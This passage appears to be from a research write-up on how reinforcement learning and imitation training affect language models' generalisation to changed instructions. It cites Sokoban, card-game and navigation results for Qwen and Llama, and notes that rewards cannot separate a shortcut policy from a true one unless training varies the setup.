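The training objective may explain why reinforcement learning did less damage than imitation when the prompts never changed. In the navigation task, both methods trained only on compass directions. Reinforcement learning rewarded the correct action at each step, which is essentially what the demonstrations contained, so it had no extra information about whole routes. Yet the model trained with reinforcement learning improved at relative directions, while the one trained by imitation almost stopped using them.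 A likely reason is that reinforcement learning adjusts answers the model already gives, while imitation pushes it towards someone else's exact words and may change it more. Lin, Sang and colleagues penalised imitation for moving too far from the original model, which helped with new instructions, but less than varied prompts did.

Reinforcement learning's advantage over imitation isn't consistent when the models write out their reasoning under both methods. With prompts that never changed, Qwen solved 67% of the Sokoban puzzles with renamed moves after reinforcement learning and 58% after imitating worked reasoning. For Llama, the figures were 19% and 32%. In the card game with face cards worth 5 or 7, both models did better after imitation.

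Rewards also can't distinguish between two policies that succeed equally often. If a model practised in the grey-key room with the objects in their usual corners, the sequence table would lose some rewards when it strayed from the demonstrated routes, but the corner rule would earn as much as the tracker. Researchers have to move the key during training to separate those two, whichever objective they choose.
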